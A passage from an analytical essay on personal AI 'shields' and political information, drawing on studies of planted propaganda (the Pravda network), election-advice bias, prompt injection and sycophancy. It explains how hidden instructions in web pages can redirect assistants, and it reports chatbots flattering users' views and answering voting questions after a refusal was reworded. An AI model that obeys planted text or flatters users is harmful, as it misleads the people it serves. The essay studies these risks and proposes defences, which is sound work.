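Critics doubt that the separation will last, or that users could tell if it ended. Barcay (2025), in *Advertising is Coming to AI. It’s Going to Be a Disaster*, imagines a young woman who asks a chatbot how to do well in a job interview. The chatbot starts with her clothes, perhaps because that is sensible advice, or perhaps because clothing companies bring in more advertising money than career advisers. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) raises the same problem for politics, where a model might favour a party that had paid its owner. The essay also cites Google, whose search results now include adverts that can be hard to tell from the rest.

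Neither essay documents a case in which an advertiser's money changed one of ChatGPT's answers. Users have claimed to see paid recommendations in its replies, but an honest assistant might also recommend a well-known brand. The critics' case is mainly about incentives, and what happened with GPT-4o is one reason to take it seriously. Barcay argues that if developers reward a model for advertising revenue, it could learn ways of influencing people that no engineer designed. For example, it could learn to steer conversations towards subjects that attract advertisers, even if the adverts themselves stayed in a separate box.

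Researchers could compare an assistant's answers about a company before and after that company starts to advertise, though ordinary model updates would make the comparison less reliable. Barcay wants AI companies to disclose what they reward their models for. That would help more than labelling adverts, because a label covers only the advert, not the answer above it.

### Planted sources and missing ones

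People outside the company can influence an assistant through the material it learns from or finds in a search. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that published some 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people visit the sites, so researchers suspected that the network was writing for AI systems, a practice some call LLM grooming.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of how ten leading chatbots answered questions about 15 false claims that the network had spread. Some questions were neutral, some assumed the claim was true, and some were written as if by someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about 33% of their 450 answers and linked to the network's articles in about 12%.

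A later academic study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), disputed the explanation. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues examined 416 answers from four chatbots and found that only 5% repeated disinformation. About 8% cited Pravda sites, often with a note that the claim was disputed. These citations appeared mostly in answers to questions that reliable outlets had barely covered. Researchers call such a gap a data void, and a search there can turn up propaganda because hardly anything else exists.

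The two studies differ more in how often chatbots repeated false claims than in how often they cited the network (12% and 8%). NewsGuard's harder questions may explain much of the difference in false claims. Both studies tested a few chatbots at a single point in time, and neither can show how often real users receive false answers. A chatbot that repeated a claim may also have found it outside the network, which mostly republishes material from other Russian sources.

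A city election could easily have data voids. If the local newspaper has never covered the challenger's business record, a single website might supply everything Ana's advisor finds about it. The site's owner would not need a clever method to fool the advisor. More reporting would reduce the risk if the advisor could read it.

In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) put 36,300 questions from invented voters to five models during Japan's 2026 general election. When a voter opposed changing the constitution, the chance that a model recommended the Communist Party rose by 37 to 98 percentage points. The models rarely recommended two other parties with equally left-wing positions on that issue. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the Communist Party's open website and newspaper, which the models often cited and sometimes wrongly treated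 as independent journalism. Major Japanese news outlets block the software that AI companies use to collect pages, which may partly explain why the models relied on the party's site.

The explanation is plausible but not proven. One version of Grok drew mainly on national newspapers and still showed the largest shift towards the Communist Party. The models' training could also explain part of the pattern. The shift does not appear to be the result of a deliberate scheme, since the party only had to leave its website open.

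An assistant can also pass on the slant of another company's model to users who have never opened that model. xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model Grok, in October 2025, and by March 2026 AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares how Wikipedia and Grokipedia report that Ohio's governor signed a law against abortion. Wikipedia reports it neutrally, while Grokipedia begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate".

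### Reading hostile text

An attacker can go further than planting a false claim and hide instructions in text that the assistant reads. This technique, called prompt injection, worries Marchal and colleagues. It works because a language model receives the company's instructions, Ana's question and any web page the assistant opens as one stream of text. Developers can train the model to obey some parts and treat others as mere information, but nothing inside the model strictly enforces the difference.

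The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection completely. It compared prompt injection with an older kind of attack on databases, which programmers learned to stop by keeping commands separate from data. Language models don't separate the two, so the centre recommends limiting the damage that a misled system can do. In 2023, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had already described the weakness as intrinsic to these systems.

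A shield is especially exposed to attack because it has to read messages from people who want to fool its user. An old-fashioned spam filter also reads hostile mail, but it only produces a score. Ana's personal AI can also write explanations, remember things about her and perhaps act for her, so an attacker who gained control of it could do more than get one message through. Its makers could reduce the danger by giving the part that reads strangers' messages no access to her private data and no power to act.

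Text can also affect an assistant without containing any instruction, so a defence that searches for suspicious commands would miss it. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tried to argue AI agents out of an opinion on a controversial subject, then gave them unrelated work. When doing web research, these agents took 56% longer and visited 16% more websites than agents that had first had a neutral conversation of the same form.

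But the result is weaker evidence of persuasion than it seems. Agents with no earlier conversation visited 2.5 websites on average, nearly the same as the 2.4 for agents that had been given the argument. The neutral group was the outlier, at 2.1. The agents' behaviour also shifted about as much when the argument hadn't changed their stated opinion. The main experiments used only one small model. The study shows that earlier text can affect later work on a different subject, but not that anyone could use this to push an advisor towards a particular candidate.

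### Chatbots as voting advisors

Some voters already ask AI for the kind of help Ana wants. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *'Who should I vote for?'* (2026) describes a woman in Los Angeles County who faced dozens of local contests, photographed her ballot and asked Claude for help.

Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), compared voting advice from four well-known chatbots with that of Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two online questionnaires that match voters' opinions to party positions. Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports that several other parties almost never appeared,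 even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

The regulator attributed the faults to the way chatbots work, as reported in TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*, and did not accuse anyone of planning them. The test covered one election and did not measure whether anyone voted differently. It also used the questionnaires as its standard, so it could not have found faults in them. Still, the questionnaires gave voters a simpler way to match their opinions to a party without AI, and the chatbots did not reproduce the questionnaires' results.

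American models gave more one-sided answers when researchers forced them to choose. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a test of nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterm elections. The researchers used the developer interface and demanded one name without hedging. Grok 4.7 named Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named Democrats in 97%. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question, but answered after simple rewording.

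The two biases seem to have different causes. In 30 races with web search switched off, the OpenAI model still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, so its preference probably came from training. Grok refused to choose in 27 of those races and named Democrats in the other three, so its Republican preference apparently came from the terms it searched for and the sources it found, which often included conservative voter guides. Thirty races is a small sample, but the difference matters for fixing such biases, because changing an assistant's sources would do little about a preference it learned in training.

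OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what people see when they use ChatGPT. In Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, the company says that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show detectable political bias. That figure and the 97% can both be right, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics and a model can have a strong preference that rarely shows in its responses. OpenAI's figure also depends on its own definition of bias.

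A Pew Research Center survey, cited in the same IBTimes UK article, found that 8% of American adults had used chatbots for election information. Of these, 76% wanted to know candidates' policy positions, and 40% (about 3% of all adults) wanted help choosing how to vote. An assistant that refuses to name a candidate can still influence users through the issues it looks up. In the test, GPT-6.1 Sol searched more often for healthcare and abortion, and Grok for immigration, taxes and crime. Ana chose the issue herself when she asked about housing on Friday, but if she had asked only how the candidates differ, her advisor would have chosen it for her.

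## Evidence on shields that keep out too much

Owners, sponsors and attackers caused many of the failures described so far. But a shield can also do harm while doing what its user wants. Suppose Ana leans towards the mayor and finds the challenger's campaign irritating. A shield that spares her the irritation could leave her knowing less about the election than a neighbour without one.

### Missing voices and distrusted voices

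The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised this worry in the web's early years. He used the phrase "the Daily Me" for a newspaper containing only what its one reader has chosen, and argued that citizens of a democracy also need to come across things they didn't choose. Ana's personal AI could produce a more thorough Daily Me than any news website, because it also handles her private messages and can rewrite what it lets through.

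The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two ways people lose touch with opposing views. In an epistemic bubble, they don't hear those views, sometimes just because their friends all think alike. In an echo chamber, they may hear them but have already learned to distrust the people who hold them. Either can produce epistemic closure, but the remedies differ. Ana could leave a bubble by reading the challenger's leaflet. In an echo chamber, reading it might entrench her view, because somebody has already told her that the challenger's people lie, and she would take the leaflet's unwelcome burglary figure as another lie.

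A filter that hides the challenger's messages creates a bubble. Showing them under the label "possible manipulation" instead risks creating an echo chamber, because a warning attached to one side makes everything that side says suspect. Prebunking also warns people in advance, but many newer lessons are about a technique that either side might use.

### How complaints could teach a shield to take sides

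Suppose Ana's shield starts out fair and has a button for reporting manipulation it missed. In the first month, she gets 50 political messages from each side, and 10 from each side are manipulative. She notices the challenger's tricks more quickly than the mayor's, and she reports a few honest messages because they annoy her.

| Messages in one month | For the mayor | For the challenger |
|---|---|---|
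| Manipulative | 10 | 10 |
| Manipulative and reported by Ana | 2 | 8 |
| Honest | 40 | 40 |
| Honest but reported by Ana | 0 | 8 |
| All reports | 2 | 16 |

Both sides manipulate equally, but Ana is eight times as likely to report a message for the challenger. A shield trained to predict her reports will therefore learn to treat support for the challenger as a sign of manipulation. The next month, it puts warnings on more of the challenger's messages. The warnings make Ana more suspicious, so she reports 16 of the honest ones instead of 8. If her other reports stay the same, she is now 12 times as likely to report a message for the challenger.

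Eventually Ana tires of the warnings and lets the shield hide whatever it would have flagged. After that, her reports can make the shield stricter but hardly ever more lenient, because she doesn't see the messages it wrongly hides. When a local reporter finds that the mayor broke the law, the shield hides the story because it resembles messages Ana used to report.

This case is hypothetical, but *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) tested the step the rest depends on. The researchers trained pairs of identical language models on simulated feedback based on American survey data. Simulated Democrats supplied 90% of the feedback for one copy and simulated Republicans 90% for the other. On 160 new questions that strongly divide the parties, the two copies chose different answers 12%, 21% or 41% of the time, depending on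 the model. In every run, the copy trained mainly on Democratic feedback gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats.

The researchers didn't train pairs of copies on the same feedback for comparison, so some of the differences may be random. The training was also strong. With lighter training, the copies of two models differed on only 3% to 4% of the questions. But a shield that learns only from Ana gets feedback that is more one-sided than a 90% majority. The most responsive model also diverged on subjects that the researchers had left out of its training. If a shield behaved the same way, Ana's complaints about housing leaflets could change how it treats messages about policing.

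Some assistants already adjust to a user's politics without drawing complaints. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT inferred users' political views from its memory and their custom instructions, then tailored its answers to those views even on other subjects. In the 7,500 test conversations of *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Grok accommodated users on contentious topics, such as gun control, where they had revealed no view. A user who sees only her own conversation can't tell that this is happening.

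*AI Pandering* reports that chatbots moved towards users' initial views in 60% to 90% of conversations and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The users were invented personas, and the effect was strongest for those with extreme views, so it may be weaker for most real voters.

### Agreeable assistants make people more certain

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) reports an early experiment on whether an AI that shares people's opinions affects what they look for. Just over 200 Americans used an AI search tool based on GPT-4 to research a controversial topic, such as universal health care. The tool favoured the participant's own view, opposed it or stayed neutral. By the researchers' measure, participants searched for support for their existing view 42.9% of the time on average with the agreeing tool, 15.6% with the neutral one and 12.3% with the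 opposing one.

Participants noticed when the tool opposed them, but they rated the agreeing tool as only slightly more biased than the neutral one, and that difference could have been due to chance. They made fewer than four searches each on average, and the agreeing tool's effect on their opinions was small and only borderline significant. Still, the bias ratings suggest that people won't reliably report a shield that is biased towards their own views.

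Rathje, Ye and colleagues found the same blind spot in a larger study, the preprint *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the methods. Participants rated their opinion on an issue such as gun control and their certainty about it, talked briefly with a chatbot, then gave both ratings again. The researchers had told some chatbots to validate the participant's opinion and others to question it, while a control group talked about cats and dogs.

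Validating chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while questioning chatbots made them less extreme and less certain. People preferred the validating chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the questioning ones highly biased.

Sycophantic chatbots give users facts that favour their views and tell them they are right. In the third experiment, the researchers tested these two behaviours separately. The one-sided facts made people more extreme and certain, and the validation made them enjoy the conversation. Removing the validation from Ana's advisor would therefore make it less pleasant without fixing the main problem, which is the one-sided facts.

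*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how even a perfectly rational person could become overconfident in this way. Normally, evidence comes from the world, so some of it contradicts a false belief. A sycophantic AI instead selects evidence that would be likely if the user's belief were true. If the user treats this as a fair sample, her confidence rises but she gets no closer to the truth.

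For example, suppose Ana thinks the mayor's housing plan has an even chance of lowering rents. If the plan works, 75% of the studies of similar plans should be favourable, and if it doesn't, 50% should be. Each favourable study then multiplies the odds that the plan works by 1.5 (75/50), and each unfavourable one halves them (25/50). A fair sample of four studies might contain two of each, which would lower Ana's confidence to 36%. If her advisor picks four favourable studies, her confidence rises to 84%, even though all four studies are real.

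Sycophancy also affects how people treat each other. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Because both groups talked to an AI, part of the gap may come from the non-sycophantic AI talking people out of their position.

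The participants trusted the sycophantic AI more and were keener to use it again. Cheng and colleagues report in the study's 2025 preprint that the AI's replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. This resembles a political bubble, except that it keeps out only one person's view. The researchers also point out that developers who train models on users' ratings could reinforce sycophancy, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

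### Choosing an assistant from one's own side

In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in the UK talk to GPT-5 for three to five minutes about a subject such as taxing the rich. The AI argued for or against it, regardless of the participant's opinion. People rated the AI as more competent, trustworthy and persuasive when it agreed with them, but they changed their opinions more when it disagreed. Some of that change may only be the usual drift towards milder answers. Even so, people were poor judges of which AI had influenced them, and a shield that learned from their impressions could make the same mistake.

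Given a choice, many people pick a partisan assistant that matches their politics. In one experiment by He and colleagues, 293 Americans chose between two fact-checking chatbots after seeing which news outlets each would use. The left-leaning chatbot's sources included the Guardian and MSNBC, and the right-leaning one's included Fox News and Breitbart. 89% of liberals and 75% of moderates chose the left-leaning chatbot, while 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

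People who picked the right-leaning chatbot got less accurate verdicts on true headlines. It confirmed 80% to 86% of them, compared with 88% to 91% for the other chatbot. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about one point on a five-point scale, roughly as much as a correct verdict raised it.

Real AI products may also attract different political audiences. Törnberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude, even when participants earned money for accurate answers.

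Other evidence suggests people don't want slanted answers. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on how Americans perceive political bias in AI, reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all seemed to prefer less slanted responses. This is consistent with the choice between the two fact-checkers, because He and colleagues offered no neutral option. This preference is harder to reconcile with Rathje and colleagues' evidence that people prefer sycophantic chatbots. But people may dislike slant only when they notice it, and they rarely notice slant towards their own view.

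The essay also reports that in 2025 people judged Grok's answers the most left-wing among the major models. If Republicans were already choosing Grok then, they may have been judging it by its reputation rather than its answers. People could likewise choose a shield because its maker seems to be on their side.

### The separate worlds that were due by 2026

In a 2021 scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined that by 2026 the internet would be divided into territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda. The Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin would each control one, and most people would stay in one territory and adopt its opinions. The Chinese and Russian territories are a weak test of the forecast, because in 2021 both governments already controlled much of what their citizens saw online. The American part is easier to check.

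So far, AI has not divided Americans in this way. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026), 44% of adults ever use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. Grok and Claude, which attracted supporters of different parties in the choice experiment, have few users. About 56% of adults never use chatbots to get information about politics, according to Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026).

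The most popular models also don't represent opposing political camps. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a test in which 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested, but the article reports that even models marketed as "anti-woke" lean left.

There are some early signs of separation. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots, two of them overtly political, and warns that models could split along ideological lines. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* finds that Grokipedia's biography reads as if it had a more conservative author than Wikipedia's for nine in ten Republican politicians, but for only about half of Democrats.

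But counting users of each product could miss a division among users of the same product. If ChatGPT adapts to each person's politics, two of its users could get different accounts of the same election. Törnberg and colleagues found some evidence that this could happen. One of their models gave different answers to 19% to 24% of questions depending on whether the user was a Democrat or a Republican.

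Predictions that people would shut out opposing views online have failed before. Sharma, Liao and Xiao cite research suggesting that people avoid such views less than the theory of filter bubbles predicts, and that some seek them out. In their first experiment, users of a neutral AI search tool searched more often for support for their existing views than users of ordinary web search did, but their opinions and essays were no more one-sided afterwards.

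AI can also give people information that their usual sources leave out. Costello and colleagues found this with conspiracy theories, and He and colleagues found it with fact-checks from the other side's chatbot. So an advisor that sometimes disagrees with Ana could leave her better informed than she would be without any AI, if she keeps using it.

### Protecting a belief for good

AI could also help people keep their beliefs much longer than they can now. A religious community today can control its schools and newspapers, but its members still meet strangers and hear arguments that nobody prepared them for. A personal AI could give members an answer to every such argument or keep them from hearing it.

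The researcher Carl Shulman considered a version of this for governments in a podcast interview, *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI* (2024). He imagined Iran's ruling clerics noticing that some AI advisors weaken their users' faith and others strengthen it. The clerics would choose advisors that strengthen it, for themselves as well as for the public. Their faith would grow, and officials competing to appear loyal would demand advisors that strengthen it even more. Each choice would seem reasonable to the people making it, but the leaders could end up with beliefs they would have found extreme at the start.

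Shulman contrasted this with the Soviet Union, where Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top even though he thought much of the system was terrible. A regime that used AI to select and shape people for loyalty might never produce such a leader.

The same process could happen in a single household. Ana might tell her shield to protect her from attempts to change her religion or politics. The shield would then also block arguments for removing that protection, because they are attempts to change her mind. Wei Dai's worry about stunted moral development applies here too, even though Ana would still talk to people every day.

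Shulman also described a much more hopeful outcome. If researchers could show which AI systems give consistently good advice, opposing sides might trust the same answers. During a pandemic, for example, even an AI built by conservatives would tell a vaccine-sceptical Republican that refusing vaccines was killing conservative voters. Politicians would find it harder to ignore advice that everyone could see and check.

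The hopeful outcome seems more likely for vaccines than for religion, because people can eventually check advice about vaccines against death rates. But that outcome also requires people to choose an advisor for its record on questions that can be checked. The experiments on sycophancy suggest that many people would instead choose one that agrees with them, though none lasted long enough to show whether people would stay with an advisor whose advice kept turning out badly.

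How far anyone should interfere with a person's choice of filters is partly a moral question. An adult may decide to live in a closed religious community, and a shield that kept showing her counterarguments she didn't want would be doing what she bought it to prevent. The case for interfering is stronger when she chooses for other people, such as her children, or when her choice binds her future self. A shield could apply the filters she chose but have them expire unless she renews them, for instance every six months, after showing her what they had kept out.

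### Designing against over-blocking

The simplest safeguard is to flag messages instead of blocking them, so that Ana still has the message if the shield is wrong. But flagging can create an echo chamber if most of the warnings are on one side's messages. A warning that states what a message leaves out ("this figure covers one district, and burglaries fell citywide") seems safer than one that calls the sender manipulative, because Ana can check the missing fact without forming a view of the challenger's supporters.

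Some blocking is still useful, as with the false polling address. The shield could keep a list of the messages it blocks and why. Few people would read a long list, but a short random sample might be enough to reveal a problem. If the shield blocked 50 messages last month and 20 were honest, a random sample of five would include at least one honest message 93% of the time. Ana would still have to recognise it as honest, and by then she might see every message from the challenger as a trick.

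Ana's reports also need to distinguish dislike from deception. The shield could offer a "show me less of this" button that changes how often she sees something without attaching a warning to it. A separate "this is deceptive" button would change what the shield counts as manipulation, but only after a check that doesn't depend on her politics.

Pooling feedback from people with different politics could provide part of that check. When Törnberg and colleagues gradually replaced one-sided feedback with feedback from the whole population, the share of questions on which two copies of a small model disagreed fell from 31.9% to 3.8%. They ran each version only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. Unless its developers gave each side equal weight, a pooled shield could still favour the larger party, as in the earlier example of voters reporting leaflets. It would also be less personal and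 would need some of Ana's data.

The most direct safeguard is to test a shield with honest arguments that its user would dislike. Testers could collect 100 honest messages for each candidate, matched for subject and tone, and count how many the shield flags. If it flagged 5 for the mayor and 15 for the challenger, that would suggest bias, because a fair shield would produce a gap that large in only about one of 50 tests. Testers could also swap the candidates' names in a message and see whether the verdict changes.

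A test like this has to be repeated on the shield as Ana has trained it, because a new copy could easily pass. To keep her messages private, the shield could run the test on her phone each month and show her the result. The trial of wardens counted false alarms but didn't test whether the warden treated political opponents alike.

Somebody also has to decide which messages count as honest. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) suggests one way to share that decision. It measures the neutrality of AI answers by whether people on both sides approve of them, using ratings from 7,434 participants. Testers could likewise use only messages that supporters of both candidates accept as fair campaigning. This would keep any one company from setting the standard, but it would leave out honest messages that one side rejects, such as the report that the mayor broke the law. Testers would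 have to add some of those themselves, choosing claims that court records or other public documents had already confirmed.
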